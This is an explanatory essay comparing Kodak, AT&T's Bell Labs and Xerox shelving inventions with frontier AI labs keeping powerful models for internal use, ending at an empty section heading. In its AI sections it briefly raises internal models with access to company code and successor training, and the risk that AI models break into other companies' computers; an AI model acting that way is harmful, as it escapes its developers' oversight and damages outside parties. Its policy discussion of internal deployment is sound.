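# Dominant firms that shelved inventions: Kodak, Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and lessons for AI labs

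## What does it mean to shelve an invention, and why ask this of AI developers?

A company shelves an invention when it keeps a working technology off the market by stopping work on it, delaying a product or restricting who may use it. The best-known cases come from large American firms of the twentieth century. Kodak, which made most of its money from photographic film, built a digital camera in 1975. AT&T, the telephone monopoly that owned the research laboratory Bell Labs, had magnetic recording in the 1930s, and the copier company Xerox built a personal computer, the Alto, in 1973. Each firm paid for the research and owned the result, but other firms made much of the money from it.

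A firm can earn a poor return on its own invention even though it has the engineers, a working device, often the patents, and a head start. Holding the invention back is the obvious explanation, but not the only one. The economist David Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, describes the case of EMI, a British records, films and electronics company. In the late 1960s its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, who worked on pattern recognition, displayed a scan of a pig's brain. Clinical work followed and led to the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the human body. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and was out of the business by the eighth year. *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation* lists GE Medical Systems as the follower that won.

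EMI sold its scanner and lost anyway, so a poor return doesn't by itself show that a firm shelved an invention. To show that, one needs evidence that somebody with authority knew the invention worked and chose not to sell it, to sell it late, or to sell it only to a few customers.

### Four ways of holding back

An invention is a working device or method. Commercialization is turning it into a product that people can buy, which takes a price, a factory, a sales force and customer support. In *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, a study of companies that grew out of Xerox's research, Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) argue that a technology's value stays latent until someone commercializes it. They add that a technology has no single inherent value, because the same device would earn its developer different amounts if developed in different ways. This makes it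 hard to say what a firm gave up by holding back, since any fortune a rival later made came from the rival's version.

Firms hold back in four ways:

1. Stopping the work. Managers end a project that functions, which is the usual charge against AT&T over magnetic recording.
2. Delaying a product. The firm sells the technology, but later than it could have, as critics say of Kodak and the digital camera.
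3. Undercommercialization. The firm sells the technology in a form, at a price or to a market that captures little of its value. Xerox failed in office computers while Apple succeeded with the Macintosh, which, as Teece points out, contained many of Xerox's key ideas, such as the mouse and icons.
4. Private use without sale. The firm puts the technology to work in its own operations and offers it to nobody else. Meta did this with TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool that it ran only for Instagram and Facebook, according to Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

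The boundaries between these categories are blurry. An undercommercialized product does reach the market, so it has not strictly been shelved, but an outsider who sees only the missing profits may confuse the two. Delay can be hard to distinguish from ordinary testing. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it to the public, but few people would call that suppression. Private use is the category that matters most for AI developers. It differs from the others because a technology in daily use inside the firm may earn a great deal, whereas an unused prototype earns nothing.

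### Why a firm might not sell what it has

A firm is dominant when its customers have few alternatives, so it can set prices and choose the pace of new products without losing much business. Dominance affects how much a firm gains from a new product because of cannibalization, the loss of sales of its existing product to the new one.

Suppose a firm earns $10 a year from each customer of its old product and would earn $6 from the new one. The firm loses $4 a year on every customer who switches, while a newcomer with no old product to protect would gain $6 from the same sale. This gives the firm a reason to shelve the new product, but only while nobody else can offer it. Once a rival does, the customer will switch anyway, and the firm earns $6 if it sells the new product and nothing if it doesn't. (This calculation leaves out people who would never have bought the old product, and enough of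 them can make the new one worth selling even without a rival.) A firm's decision to shelve an invention therefore depends partly on how long it expects rivals to take to offer it.

Observers disagree about whether any AI company is dominant in this sense. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the dominant builders of the models on which other companies build their applications. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) observed in July that the top few labs overtake each other every month or two and that none can sustain a lead. These descriptions can both be true, since three firms may share a market that outsiders struggle to enter while none of them is safe from the other two. Evans's point matters more for shelving, which is a bet that a single rival with a similar model can spoil.

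Another reason a good invention may go unsold, besides fear of cannibalization, is that it does not fit the firm's business model, which is how the firm creates value for customers and gets paid for it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's fuller definition covers what the product does for its users, which users it is for, how they pay, what it costs to make and deliver, where the firm stands among suppliers and customers, and how it will hold off rivals. They argue that managers learn from a successful business model what a good opportunity looks like, and then filter out the ones that look different. On this account, competent people can pass over a promising device without trying to suppress it, because they can't see how it would make money. Xerox itself had grown by finding a way to make money from a copying technology that other leading companies had turned down.

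To profit from an invention, a firm also needs complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force and distribution. Teece sorts them by how closely they and the invention depend on each other. Generic assets serve many purposes, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory. With specialized assets, either the asset or the invention depends on the other. With cospecialized assets, the dependence runs both ways, as between Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it. Teece argues that when a technology is easy to copy and the market has settled on a standard design, commercial success depends on access to complementary assets. His example of a follower that won is IBM's personal computer of 1981. Neither its architecture nor its components were advanced for the time, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of them by the end of 1984.

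How easy a technology is to copy depends partly on the law. A patent lets its owner exclude others from using an invention for a limited period, in return for publishing how it works. A trade secret is knowledge that the firm keeps to itself. Teece considers patents weak outside chemicals and simple mechanical devices, since rivals can often invent around them at modest cost. Secrecy lasts only if the firm can release the product without revealing the method. Coca-Cola can do that with its syrup, but the inventor of the simplex algorithm, a procedure for solving a common class of optimization problems, could not have done so. Teece uses the algorithm as his example of a technology that is almost impossible to protect.

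Courts can also take exclusivity away. A consent decree is a court-approved settlement that binds a firm to specific conduct, such as licensing its patents. AT&T's 1956 decree required it to license Bell Labs' patents.

### What AI developers have, and what they sell

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. California's law on large AI developers, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines the category more precisely. It covers models that serve a wide range of tasks and whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training.

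An internal-only model is one that its developer uses but does not offer to outside customers. It can differ from a public model in its restrictions and access as well as its strength. A public model usually has restrictions that make it refuse dangerous requests, while researchers inside a company also work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with everything. Stix and colleagues add that an internal model might have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and even the training of its successors. They acknowledge that much of this is inference, because outsiders have little evidence.

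*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately separates being in use inside a company from being unavailable outside it, two properties that are easy to confuse. It classes a model as internally deployed if the model does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even when customers can also buy it. Anthropic described such a model in its spring 2026 risk report, Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff used heavily and only certain customers could get.

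Under the California law, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, by default every three months, but those summaries are exempt from the state's public records act. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a long time without having to publish a document about that particular model.

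Restricted release, in which only selected organizations get access, falls between internal-only use and general sale. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current example. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic is therefore restricting a set of abilities within a model that it otherwise sells to everybody.

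Open-weight models are at the far end. Anyone can download and run their parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour. These models set a rough limit on how long a withheld ability stays rare. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A developer that sells access over the internet keeps the parameters on its own machines, which puts it near the Coca-Cola end of Teece's range, but competitors could train their models on the answers it sells. It can prevent this by using the model only internally.

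### Why the question has come up now

The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic had already acknowledged one such model in August, an internal "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it did not plan to release.

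Not every unreleased model is a shelved product. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The company described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in Zvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Still, a model that staff rely on every day is a working technology, whatever its original purpose.

A developer may also have a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter essay from July 2026, argues that the best strategy depends on the size of the developer's lead. A developer with a large lead should sell its model at a high markup, while developers that are level should compete on the products they build with their models. A developer with a narrow lead might do best to keep its top model and use it to build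 products that rivals can't match. Stix and colleagues had made a more ambitious version of the case a year earlier. They argued that if a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, using it to build the next model could be worth more than selling it. Kodak's executives had no equivalent option, because a digital camera kept in the laboratory did not help anyone design a better one.

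The case against hoarding is mostly financial. The newsletter concedes that hoarding would probably destroy the revenue developers earn by selling access to their models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also disavowed the idea, telling an interviewer that he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands. His July statement carries some weight, but it doesn't bind the company, and staff there were debating the opposite in November.

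Safety complicates any comparison with the older firms. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills doubted that anyone could release models safely. They did not want to withhold them for profit, and some feared that executives would put profit first and release them anyway. AI models might break into other companies' computers, a risk that Kodak's digital camera did not pose. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether a firm is withholding a model for safety or for advantage, and the firm may have both motives. The public also still has an interest in models that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its best system today shapes which products exist later, and when.

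Three questions allow us to compare a film company, a telephone monopoly and an AI developer. The first is why the firm held the technology back. Possible reasons include cannibalization, a poor fit with the business model, missing complementary assets, legal trouble and danger. What managers wrote at the time is better evidence than what they or their critics remembered decades later.

How long did only one organization have the technology? This exclusivity period starts when the technology works and ends when another organization has it. It can end through independent invention, where a rival reaches the same result without copying; through a spin-off, a new company formed by people who take the technology out of the firm that developed it; or through a licence, a court order or distillation. With AI models, the start date is often harder to find than the end date, since outsiders seldom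 know when an internal model began to work.

Another question is who gained when the period ended. An imitator could gain, but former employees sometimes did well too, customers may have got a cheaper product, and the original firm could still collect royalties on a technology it had never sold.

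## Did Kodak bury the digital camera?

In the popular version, a young Kodak engineer built the first digital camera in 1975, and managers whose business depended on film told him to keep quiet about it. Other companies then sold digital cameras, and Kodak went bankrupt. Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975* says his bosses kept it from the public, and PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera* blames a lack of foresight for putting Kodak out of business.

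The story leaves out the 36 years between the prototype and the bankruptcy. In that time, Kodak patented the camera, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on digital photography, sold dozens of digital products and led the American market for digital cameras for two years. Kodak held back the 1975 camera, but it didn't bury the technology. It is harder to say whether holding back ruined the company.

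Two accounts go well beyond the popular one. For *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (2022), the management scholars Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 23 former Kodak scientists and executives and checked their memories against annual reports, speeches and internal papers. They later published a revised history, *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025). The other account is Willy Shih's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he saw the decisions firsthand but also has a record to defend. He was also one of the 23 interviewees, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

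### What Sasson built

When Steven Sasson joined Kodak in 1973, his job was to find out whether the charge-coupled device had any practical use. This chip, which Bell Labs had developed in 1969, turns the light falling on each of its cells into an electric charge. Sasson's camera converted the charges into numbers and stored them on a cassette tape. According to Business Insider, capturing the image took 50 milliseconds and recording it took 23 seconds. Sasson then moved the cassette to a separate player, which took another 30 seconds to display a black-and-white picture on a television screen. The picture was 100 by 100 pixels, or 0.01 megapixels. The camera weighed 8 pounds and was the size of a toaster, according to an Associated Press story in The Star (2005).

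Sasson gave several presentations to senior managers. They asked why anyone would want to view photographs on a television and what an electronic photo album would look like, according to Now I Know's *The First Digital Camera (That Wasn’t)*. In NextShark's *Why the Man Who Invented the Digital Camera in 1975 Was Forced*, Sasson recalls the objections that prints had been around for more than a century, were cheap, and nobody was complaining about them.

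Those were reasonable objections at the time. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that Kodak decided not to sell the camera because customers weren't interested in seeing photos on a television, the resolution was low and the cost was high. In 1981 a Kodak general manager, John Robertson, gave *Popular Photography* much the same reasons, and added convenience and size. A film company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the numbers support him. In the early 1980s, 80% of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and they took pictures as good as those of a digital camera with more than 2 million pixels, 200 times as many as Sasson's camera had.

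Sasson did not expect a quick launch either. In a 1976 technical report, he called the camera a first attempt and described a possible successor as a small device that took colour pictures in dim light and stored them on a removable memory, from which people could send them over ordinary communication lines. When colleagues asked how long that would take, he guessed 15 to 20 years, according to The Star. Kodak's first digital camera for consumers went on sale in 1994, within the 1990 to 1995 range his guess implied.

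### "Don't tell anyone about it"

The line that made the story famous comes from Sasson. The Bulletin's *At Kodak, some old things are new again* (2008) quotes him as saying that management's reaction was "that’s cute — but don’t tell anyone about it." The Bulletin is an Oregon newspaper, and the article probably first appeared in the *New York Times*, since Brown (2008), a blogger who copied part of it, reproduces a *Times* photo credit. Sasson was summing up a reaction from more than 30 years earlier and did not attribute the words to any particular manager. Companies also routinely ask engineers to keep quiet about an invention until the company has filed for a patent, so the remark, if anyone made it, may have been less sinister than it sounds now.

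The secrecy did not last. Sasson and his manager, Gareth Lloyd, applied for a patent in May 1977, and the Patent Office granted it in December 1978. From then on, anyone could look up how the camera worked. The 25 years of secrecy that Digital Camera World's *Kodak didn’t want you to see this and kept this revolutionary camera* describes can apply only to the machine itself, which Sasson kept at home for about three decades.

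A less famous remark is better evidence that managers feared the invention. In the late 1970s Lloyd asked Douglass Harvey, who headed Sasson's division, whether Sasson should continue. Harvey replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail," according to Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft. They cite no document for the exchange, so it probably came from an interview, and their published article leaves it out. But the remark resembles an earlier one by C.E.K. Mees, the founding director of Kodak's research laboratories, who told staff working on photocopiers that he hated to see them do it because it would help others displace film. Although Harvey hoped Sasson's work would fail, he let it continue rather than burying it.

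### Why film paid so well

Harvey's hope made commercial sense. Kodak's founder, George Eastman, had built the company on cheap cameras that created customers for expensive film. In 1900 Kodak's Brownie camera cost $1, a new roll of film 15 cents, and developing and printing a roll 40 cents. Eastman estimated that each camera would use at least 20 rolls, so the buyer of a $1 camera would spend at least $3 on film and $8 on developing and printing.

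Film was also very hard to make. Factories coated 60-inch-wide plastic sheets with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet per minute and in the dark. Shih writes in MIT Sloan Management Review that only Fujifilm of Japan and the European firm Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to challenge Kodak seriously. When Sasson built his prototype, Kodak had 90% of American film sales and 85% of camera sales, according to a Harvard case study cited by Photocritic International. Shops had a stake in film too, because customers made separate trips to buy it, drop it off and collect the prints, and often bought something else each time.

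Switching to digital would have left Kodak selling low-margin cameras without the high-margin film. Sasson described his system as one with "no consumables at all" in the capture and display of pictures. To earn as much from a Brownie that needed no film, Kodak would have had to add the profit on $11 of film and processing to the price of the camera, and competitors with no film business could have undercut it.

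Gary DiCamillo, who ran the instant-photography company Polaroid, saw the same problem. He said in 1997 that digital photography needed printed pictures to be profitable. "Unless there is a consumable component, the business model falls apart," he said in an interview quoted by Vinokurova and Kapoor. Kodak's managers also looked for something that digital customers would have to buy repeatedly.

### What Kodak did with digital photography

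By 1978, according to the 2022 draft, Kodak was forecasting that digital technology would replace film sometime in the 2000s. The forecast was accurate, since digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. It also gave Kodak a reason to wait, because it implied two more decades of film profits.

A firm has less reason to shelve a product once a rival can offer it. Kodak began to face such a rival in August 1981, when Sony demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic camera that stored 50 pictures on a small floppy disk and displayed them on a television. The Mavica recorded images as analogue video, but observers saw it as the start of filmless photography. The prototype had 279,300 pixels, and Sony expected to charge about $660.

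Sony then needed six years to bring the Mavica to market. Canon reached the market first, in July 1986, with a camera that cost $2,595, plus $2,695 for a viewer and $6,500 for a colour printer. When the Mavica reached American shops in 1987, it cost $4,000, about six times Sony's first estimate. By then Sony had shifted its target customers from families to newspapers, which wanted to send pictures by telephone.

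Kodak was meanwhile developing its own electronics. A group of 22 researchers started working on image sensors in 1972 and made its first working device in 1979. In 1987 the company launched a range of equipment for electronic pictures, including players and a transceiver that sent images over telephone lines. CBS used the transceiver in 1989 to get pictures out of Tiananmen Square after the Chinese government blocked satellite video. The range did not include a camera. Kodak had developed one but never marketed it, as Vinokurova and Kapoor mention in a footnote.

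That camera is a better candidate for a shelved product than Sasson's because Canon was already selling a similar one, which showed that such a camera could be made. The footnote doesn't explain the decision. Managers may have been protecting film sales, or they may have judged from the rival cameras' prices and picture quality that the market was tiny.

Kodak did sell digital cameras to professional photographers who could pay for quality. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986, and in 1991 it launched a camera that combined Kodak electronics with a Nikon body. The camera came in six models that cost $20,000 to $25,000, and Kodak had sold 974 units by 1994.

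For consumers, Kodak preferred hybrids, products that added digital features while leaving film in the camera. The most ambitious was Photo CD, which went on sale in 1992. Customers took pictures on film as usual, and the photo shop returned a disc with up to 100 high-resolution scans, of about 18 million pixels each, to view on a television. Kodak hoped these images would make rivals' electronic cameras look unacceptable, but consumers weren't interested. Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 people for a later version of the draft, which concludes that Photo CD suited businesses that used many pictures, such as estate agents, but that Kodak marketed it to families because the consumer division had the most money to spend. A new film format with digital features followed in 1996. The companies behind it expected to sell 8 million cameras in 1997 and sold less than half that.

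Kodak also made the QuickTake 100, a $749 digital camera that Apple sold under its own name from 1994. Apple sold 80,000 in the first year, eight times as many as all the digital cameras sold until then. Kodak had expected to break even on digital products in 1997, but lost $440 million on them that year. George Fisher, whom Kodak had hired from the electronics company Motorola as its chief executive, later said that the company had expected digital to come fast and had needed an interim strategy when it didn't.

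Kodak's digital business finally broke even in 2003, and the company sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other in 2004 and 2005. Estimates of its earlier market share conflict, possibly because they cover different markets. Forrester's *TIER* gives Kodak 27% of the American market in 1999 and 15% in 2003, while Hansell's *Kodak Updates Its Brownie to Compete in a Digital Age* (2004) gives it about 5% in 2000. Forrester puts its share at 7% by 2010.

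Kodak also made money by requiring other camera makers to license its basic digital patents. Vinokurova and Kapoor call this an important source of revenue as film declined, but they give no amounts, so it's impossible to say how much of its digital losses Kodak recovered. Most of the licensing income probably came from inventions later than Sasson's camera. Snopes credits the patent on that camera with "substantial sums", but the patent would have expired by 1997 under American law, two years before worldwide digital camera sales reached a million a year.

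Then the market for cameras collapsed. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and within a few years most people had no need for a separate camera. Phones also let them share pictures without printing any, which hurt the line of inkjet printers Kodak had just launched in the hope that ink sales would replace film sales. Kodak was paying to expand the printer business and to shut down film factories at the same time. It ran short of cash and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

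### Did Kodak protect film, or was digital a bad business?

Other evidence besides Harvey's remark supports the case that Kodak held digital photography back to protect film. Bill Lloyd, Kodak's chief technology officer in 2008 (not Sasson's manager), told The Bulletin that the company seemed to have developed "antibodies against anything that might compete with film." He had been there for five years and was still finding technologies that earlier managers had left unused. Vinokurova and Kapoor write in their later draft that Sasson's work met internal resistance because managers worried about cannibalizing a highly profitable film business and doubted that the technology would suit consumers. In the earlier draft, they write that managers tried to postpone the change to digital in their most profitable markets, amateur photography and cinema film.

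The same authors' published article nonetheless rejects the protection of film as the main reason for Kodak's failure, concluding that fear of losing film sales probably played a part in some decisions but can't explain the decline on its own. Managers who saw digital photography coming did not know when it would arrive, and for 20 years their investments in it lost money while film kept earning. Shareholders had little patience with those losses. In 1992 the securities analyst Ty Govatos thought Kodak was investing too much in digital, the opposite of what its critics say now. He complained of its "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he said was costing the company $200 million to $400 million a year.

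Shih argues that digital photography turned out to be a different kind of business from film. Making film took a century of chemical know-how, but a digital camera is modular, so a good engineer can buy the sensor, chips and other parts from suppliers and assemble them. More than 70 firms were selling digital cameras by the end of 1998. Competition on that scale drives prices down towards costs, and Kodak had the costs of a film company. Those costs were also hard to cut. Kodak couldn't make a large batch of film and store it, because film expires, and its machines were too big to make small batches cheaply. Shih remembers annual sales of one type of film falling below a single production run.

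He calls the charge that Kodak compromised its digital work to protect film "overblown" and points out that his division was separate from the film business and built a leading market share. Craig McGowan, a product manager in that division, commented under the article that he had seen no lack of commitment to digital.

But in another comment, Stephen Waybright, an engineer who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, disputes Shih's dates. He argues that the company threw away its chance before Shih arrived. In 1990 Waybright was chief engineer of Image Magic, a system for making fantasy photographs that Kodak first installed at Disney's Epcot theme park. It could send pictures to a printing centre in Ohio, which delivered prints anywhere in the continental United States the next day. He thought the obvious next steps were to let owners of Apple computers use the same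 centre and later to build a picture-sharing service around it. Kodak's strategy, he writes, was to grow digital "only where it was not potentially parasitic to film".

Waybright is defending his own idea, and he wrote after Facebook had shown what picture sharing could be worth. But his objection is strong, because nothing in Shih's article about the years from 1997 contradicts it. Replying to a different reader, Shih described his time at Kodak as "a limited slice of history". Another of his replies gives Waybright some support. Shih recalled that the film side of the company bought a start-up called PictureVision and gave it exclusive rights to online photo printing, which worked against the digital division's goals. So film managers could still obstruct digital products after Kodak had set up a separate division for them.

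The two explanations mostly cover different things. Kodak's desire to protect film helps explain which products it chose, especially the hybrids, and perhaps why it left Waybright's printing service undeveloped. Thin margins and modular parts explain why Kodak made so little money even when it sold good digital cameras in large numbers. The evidence doesn't show how much Kodak would have earned if it had cared less about protecting film, and the people best placed to judge had all taken sides.

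### Would an earlier launch have saved Kodak?

A Kodak digital camera launched in the late 1970s would almost certainly have failed. Sony, an electronics company with no film business to protect, started from a far better prototype than Sasson's and still took six years to produce a $4,000 camera that few families would have wanted.

The late 1980s and early 1990s are less clear. Kodak had the best sensors, a trusted name and a camera that it chose not to sell. A firm less worried about film might have sold cheaper digital cameras under its own name before 1994, or opened an online printing service when home computers began to spread. That could have brought several years of leadership and more patents, but probably not lasting profits from cameras, since Kodak did reach first place in the United States in 2004 and smartphones soon wiped out most of its gains. A picture-sharing service might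 have survived the smartphone, but McGowan doubts that Kodak could have beaten Facebook at social networks or Apple at phones.

Fujifilm's survival also suggests that digital cameras would not have saved Kodak. Fujifilm had 81,000 employees at its peak, compared with more than 145,000 at Kodak, and spent a similar share of its sales on research. It sold digital cameras too, but Shih thinks it stood out because it applied its skill in chemistry and coating to other products. Fujifilm moved into pharmaceuticals and cosmetics.

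Kodak had tried something similar. In 1988 it borrowed money to buy the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion. It sold Sterling's businesses in 1994, when the debt was making further investment difficult, having already spun off its chemicals subsidiary. Fisher explained that film was the only one of Kodak's three main businesses that generated much cash, and that it couldn't support the other two. Fujifilm's success is only one case, so it doesn't prove that Kodak would have survived by keeping those businesses.

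For a long time, waiting did Kodak little visible harm. Its share price peaked at $94.25 in February 1997, more than 21 years after Sasson finished his camera, and its film sales did not begin to fall until 2001. By switching to digital earlier, Kodak would have given up some of its film profits for a product that even the leading sellers struggled to make money on.

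## What did Bell Labs invent and hold back, and what was it made to share?

Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, invented the type of chip that Steven Sasson used in his camera. AT&T paid for a lot of research that proved more useful outside telephony than in it, and critics accuse it of burying some of the results, usually citing magnetic recording and the mobile telephone. But Bell Labs also invented the transistor, and AT&T was licensing it to other companies within five years.

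### A monopoly with its own laboratory

AT&T ran most of the telephone service in the United States through its regional companies. It owned Western Electric, which made the telephones and switching equipment, and in January 1925 it organized Bell Telephone Laboratories to combine its research and development, according to the Museum of Magnetic Sound Recording. The whole group was known as the Bell System. The government accepted the monopoly and regulated its prices.

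Regulators generally let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return on its invested capital. Research was one of those costs, so subscribers paid for it in their telephone bills even when it led to no product. The law professor Tim Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an extract from his 2010 book *The Master Switch*, calls this in effect a tax on Americans that funded basic research. This arrangement let the laboratory work on problems with no early payoff. It also left AT&T with little to gain from quickly releasing a device that might disrupt the telephone business, since no rival was likely to take its customers in the meantime.

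AT&T decided what people could connect to its lines, so a rival that built an answering machine needed AT&T's permission to plug it in. Kodak had no similar power to stop people from buying a Sony camera.

### Hickman's answering machine

AT&T did not invent magnetic recording or the answering machine. Valdemar Poulsen, an engineer at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, applied in 1898 for a patent on the telegraphone, which recorded sound on steel wire. According to Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000), a version went on sale in the United States in 1903 for dictation and for taking telephone messages. The messages were often incomprehensible, and the wire tended to jam. The American company behind it went bankrupt in 1915 after selling a few hundred machines.

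Most of what historians know about AT&T's own attempt at magnetic recording comes from Mark Clark, who worked through the Bell archives and published "Suppressing Innovation" in *Technology and Culture* in 1993. *Better, Faster, Cheaper*, a law review article on suppressed technologies by Saunders and Levine (2004), summarizes his findings in detail. Bell Labs had already developed a sound system for films when it decided in 1930 to fund research on magnetic recording. Outside companies, including the dictation-machine maker Dictaphone, urged it to produce recorders.

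The work went to the engineer Clarence Hickman, who started with a telegraphone, a magnetic recorder that used wire. A magnetic recorder converts sound into an electric current, which magnetizes a metal strip or wire as it moves past a magnet. On playback, the magnetized metal produces a matching current. The two poles of the telegraphone's recording magnet sat at slightly different points along the wire, so the magnetism ran lengthwise and spread. The wire had to move at six to ten feet per second to keep successive sounds from overlapping.

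Hickman replaced the wire with steel tape one or two thousandths of an inch thick and put the poles directly opposite each other, on either side of it, so the magnetism went straight through the tape and hardly spread. Hickman's *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* reports that 16 inches per second was enough to record frequencies of up to 8,000 cycles per second, and that half that speed was often enough for speech. A coil of tape nine inches across held half an hour of sound, and the user could erase it and record again. In a 1978 letter to his great-niece, reproduced in Brady's *Clarence Hickman #2* (1999), Hickman said of the idea, "I claim that this did not require much brain."

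By 1934 he had built an answering machine about six feet tall. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* reports that for six months that year, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded message and could leave one of their own. Saunders and Levine add that the machine passed limited field tests. AT&T had a working device and companies asking for something like it, so this is a clearer case of shelving than Sasson's camera.

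### Why management stopped

AT&T's management abandoned the commercial development of magnetic recording because it thought recorders would make people use the telephone less. According to internal memoranda that Clark found, managers expected businesspeople to negotiate less by telephone if the other side might be recording them, and expected people to stop using the telephone to discuss anything illegal or immoral. Wiretapping was legal at the time, and customers already worried about privacy. In 1930 an AT&T executive wrote that if callers thought a recorder might be on the line, "it would greatly restrict the use of the telephone."

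That memo was written the year Bell Labs decided to fund the research, four years before Hickman's trial, so the objection did not come from any problem with his machine. The company let its engineers spend several years on a product that at least one executive already considered dangerous to sell, much as Kodak let Sasson continue while his division head hoped he would fail.

AT&T's fear differed somewhat from Kodak's, because an answering machine needs a telephone to work, while a digital camera replaces film. The machine could have raised AT&T's income, since callers did not pay for long-distance calls that nobody answered. Managers had a commercial reason to shelve it only if they believed it would deter more calls than it saved. The American Telegraphone Company, which went bankrupt in 1915, claimed that AT&T stood to lose up to a third of its business, but the company had failed to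 sell its own recorders and had a motive to blame AT&T.

There is no sign that AT&T ever tested the belief, and later experience counts against it. By the early 1990s, three in five American households had an answering machine, and people kept using the telephone. Clark, quoted by Saunders and Levine, attributed the decision to "ideological reasons stemming from the corporate culture of the Bell system." The company was committed to universal service, a telephone network that everybody used, and managers saw recording as a threat to it.

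Clark found other motives. AT&T wanted to control every device attached to its circuits, and it knew that expanding into new markets would attract attention from antitrust authorities. The antitrust worry might explain why AT&T did not sell tape recorders to film studios, but it poorly explains why the company refused to sell an accessory for its own telephones.

According to Recording History's *AT&T’s Response*, AT&T and its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also barred other companies' answering machines from AT&T's network for a number of years. In 1936 AT&T instead let customers forward their calls to a distant switchboard, where an operator at a private answering service wrote down the message. AT&T leased the special switchboards to these services, so it made money from unanswered calls without letting anybody record them.

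### Did AT&T hide the invention for 60 years?

Wu goes further, writing that AT&T ordered the Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage soon after Hickman demonstrated his machine, and that the company "suppressed and concealed" the work for more than 60 years. He also notes that computers came to depend on magnetic storage, which makes the loss sound enormous.

The 60 years run from Hickman's trial in 1934 to Clark's article in 1993, which is how long it took a historian to find the laboratory notebook and the memoranda. The public got answering machines sooner than that, and the recording research was never secret.

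Hickman published "Delayed Speech" in the laboratory's magazine in 1933, and in about 1937 he described his method in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, with diagrams and measurements. In 1936 Bell Labs built a tape recorder that let people hear how they sounded on the telephone, and took it to many exhibitions and to the New York World's Fair. AT&T also demonstrated a two-channel stereo recorder at the fair. *Magnetic Recording Equipment* (Begun, 1949), a chapter by an engineer who built competing machines, describes both recorders and reproduces photographs that Bell Labs supplied.

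The Bell System also sold a recorder, the Mirrophone, which Western Electric began making in early 1940. It recorded about a minute of speech on a loop of metal tape. Begun writes that the company intended it for voice training and for weather announcements over the telephone. By 1942 radio stations, drama groups and classes for new telephone operators were using it, according to a magazine report reproduced in OneTubeRadio's *Mirrorphone, 1942*. If AT&T ordered a stop to all research into magnetic recording in the mid-1930s, the order can't have ended all the work.

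Wu is right about the answering machine, the product that mattered most. AT&T shelved it without disclosing why, and the Mirrophone did not answer telephones. But AT&T also published its magnetic recording method and sold the technology for other uses, so "undercommercialization" describes its treatment of recording as a whole better than "concealment" does.

AT&T introduced an answering machine, the Peatrophone, in 1951, 17 years after Hickman's trial. It was the size of a milk crate and used two phonograph turntables, one for the greeting and one for the messages, rather than Hickman's tape. Magnetic answering machines from other makers reached the American market in 1953.

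Even then they spread slowly. At the beginning of the 1970s a good machine still cost $800 to $900, and telephone companies required customers to connect it through an expensive coupling device. AT&T said the devices protected the network from damage, but they also shielded AT&T from competition. Sales quadrupled between 1982 and 1986 as the average price fell below $100 and the connection rules disappeared. Since prices and rules changed at about the same time, it's hard to say how much of the delay AT&T caused.

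### How tape recording reached America

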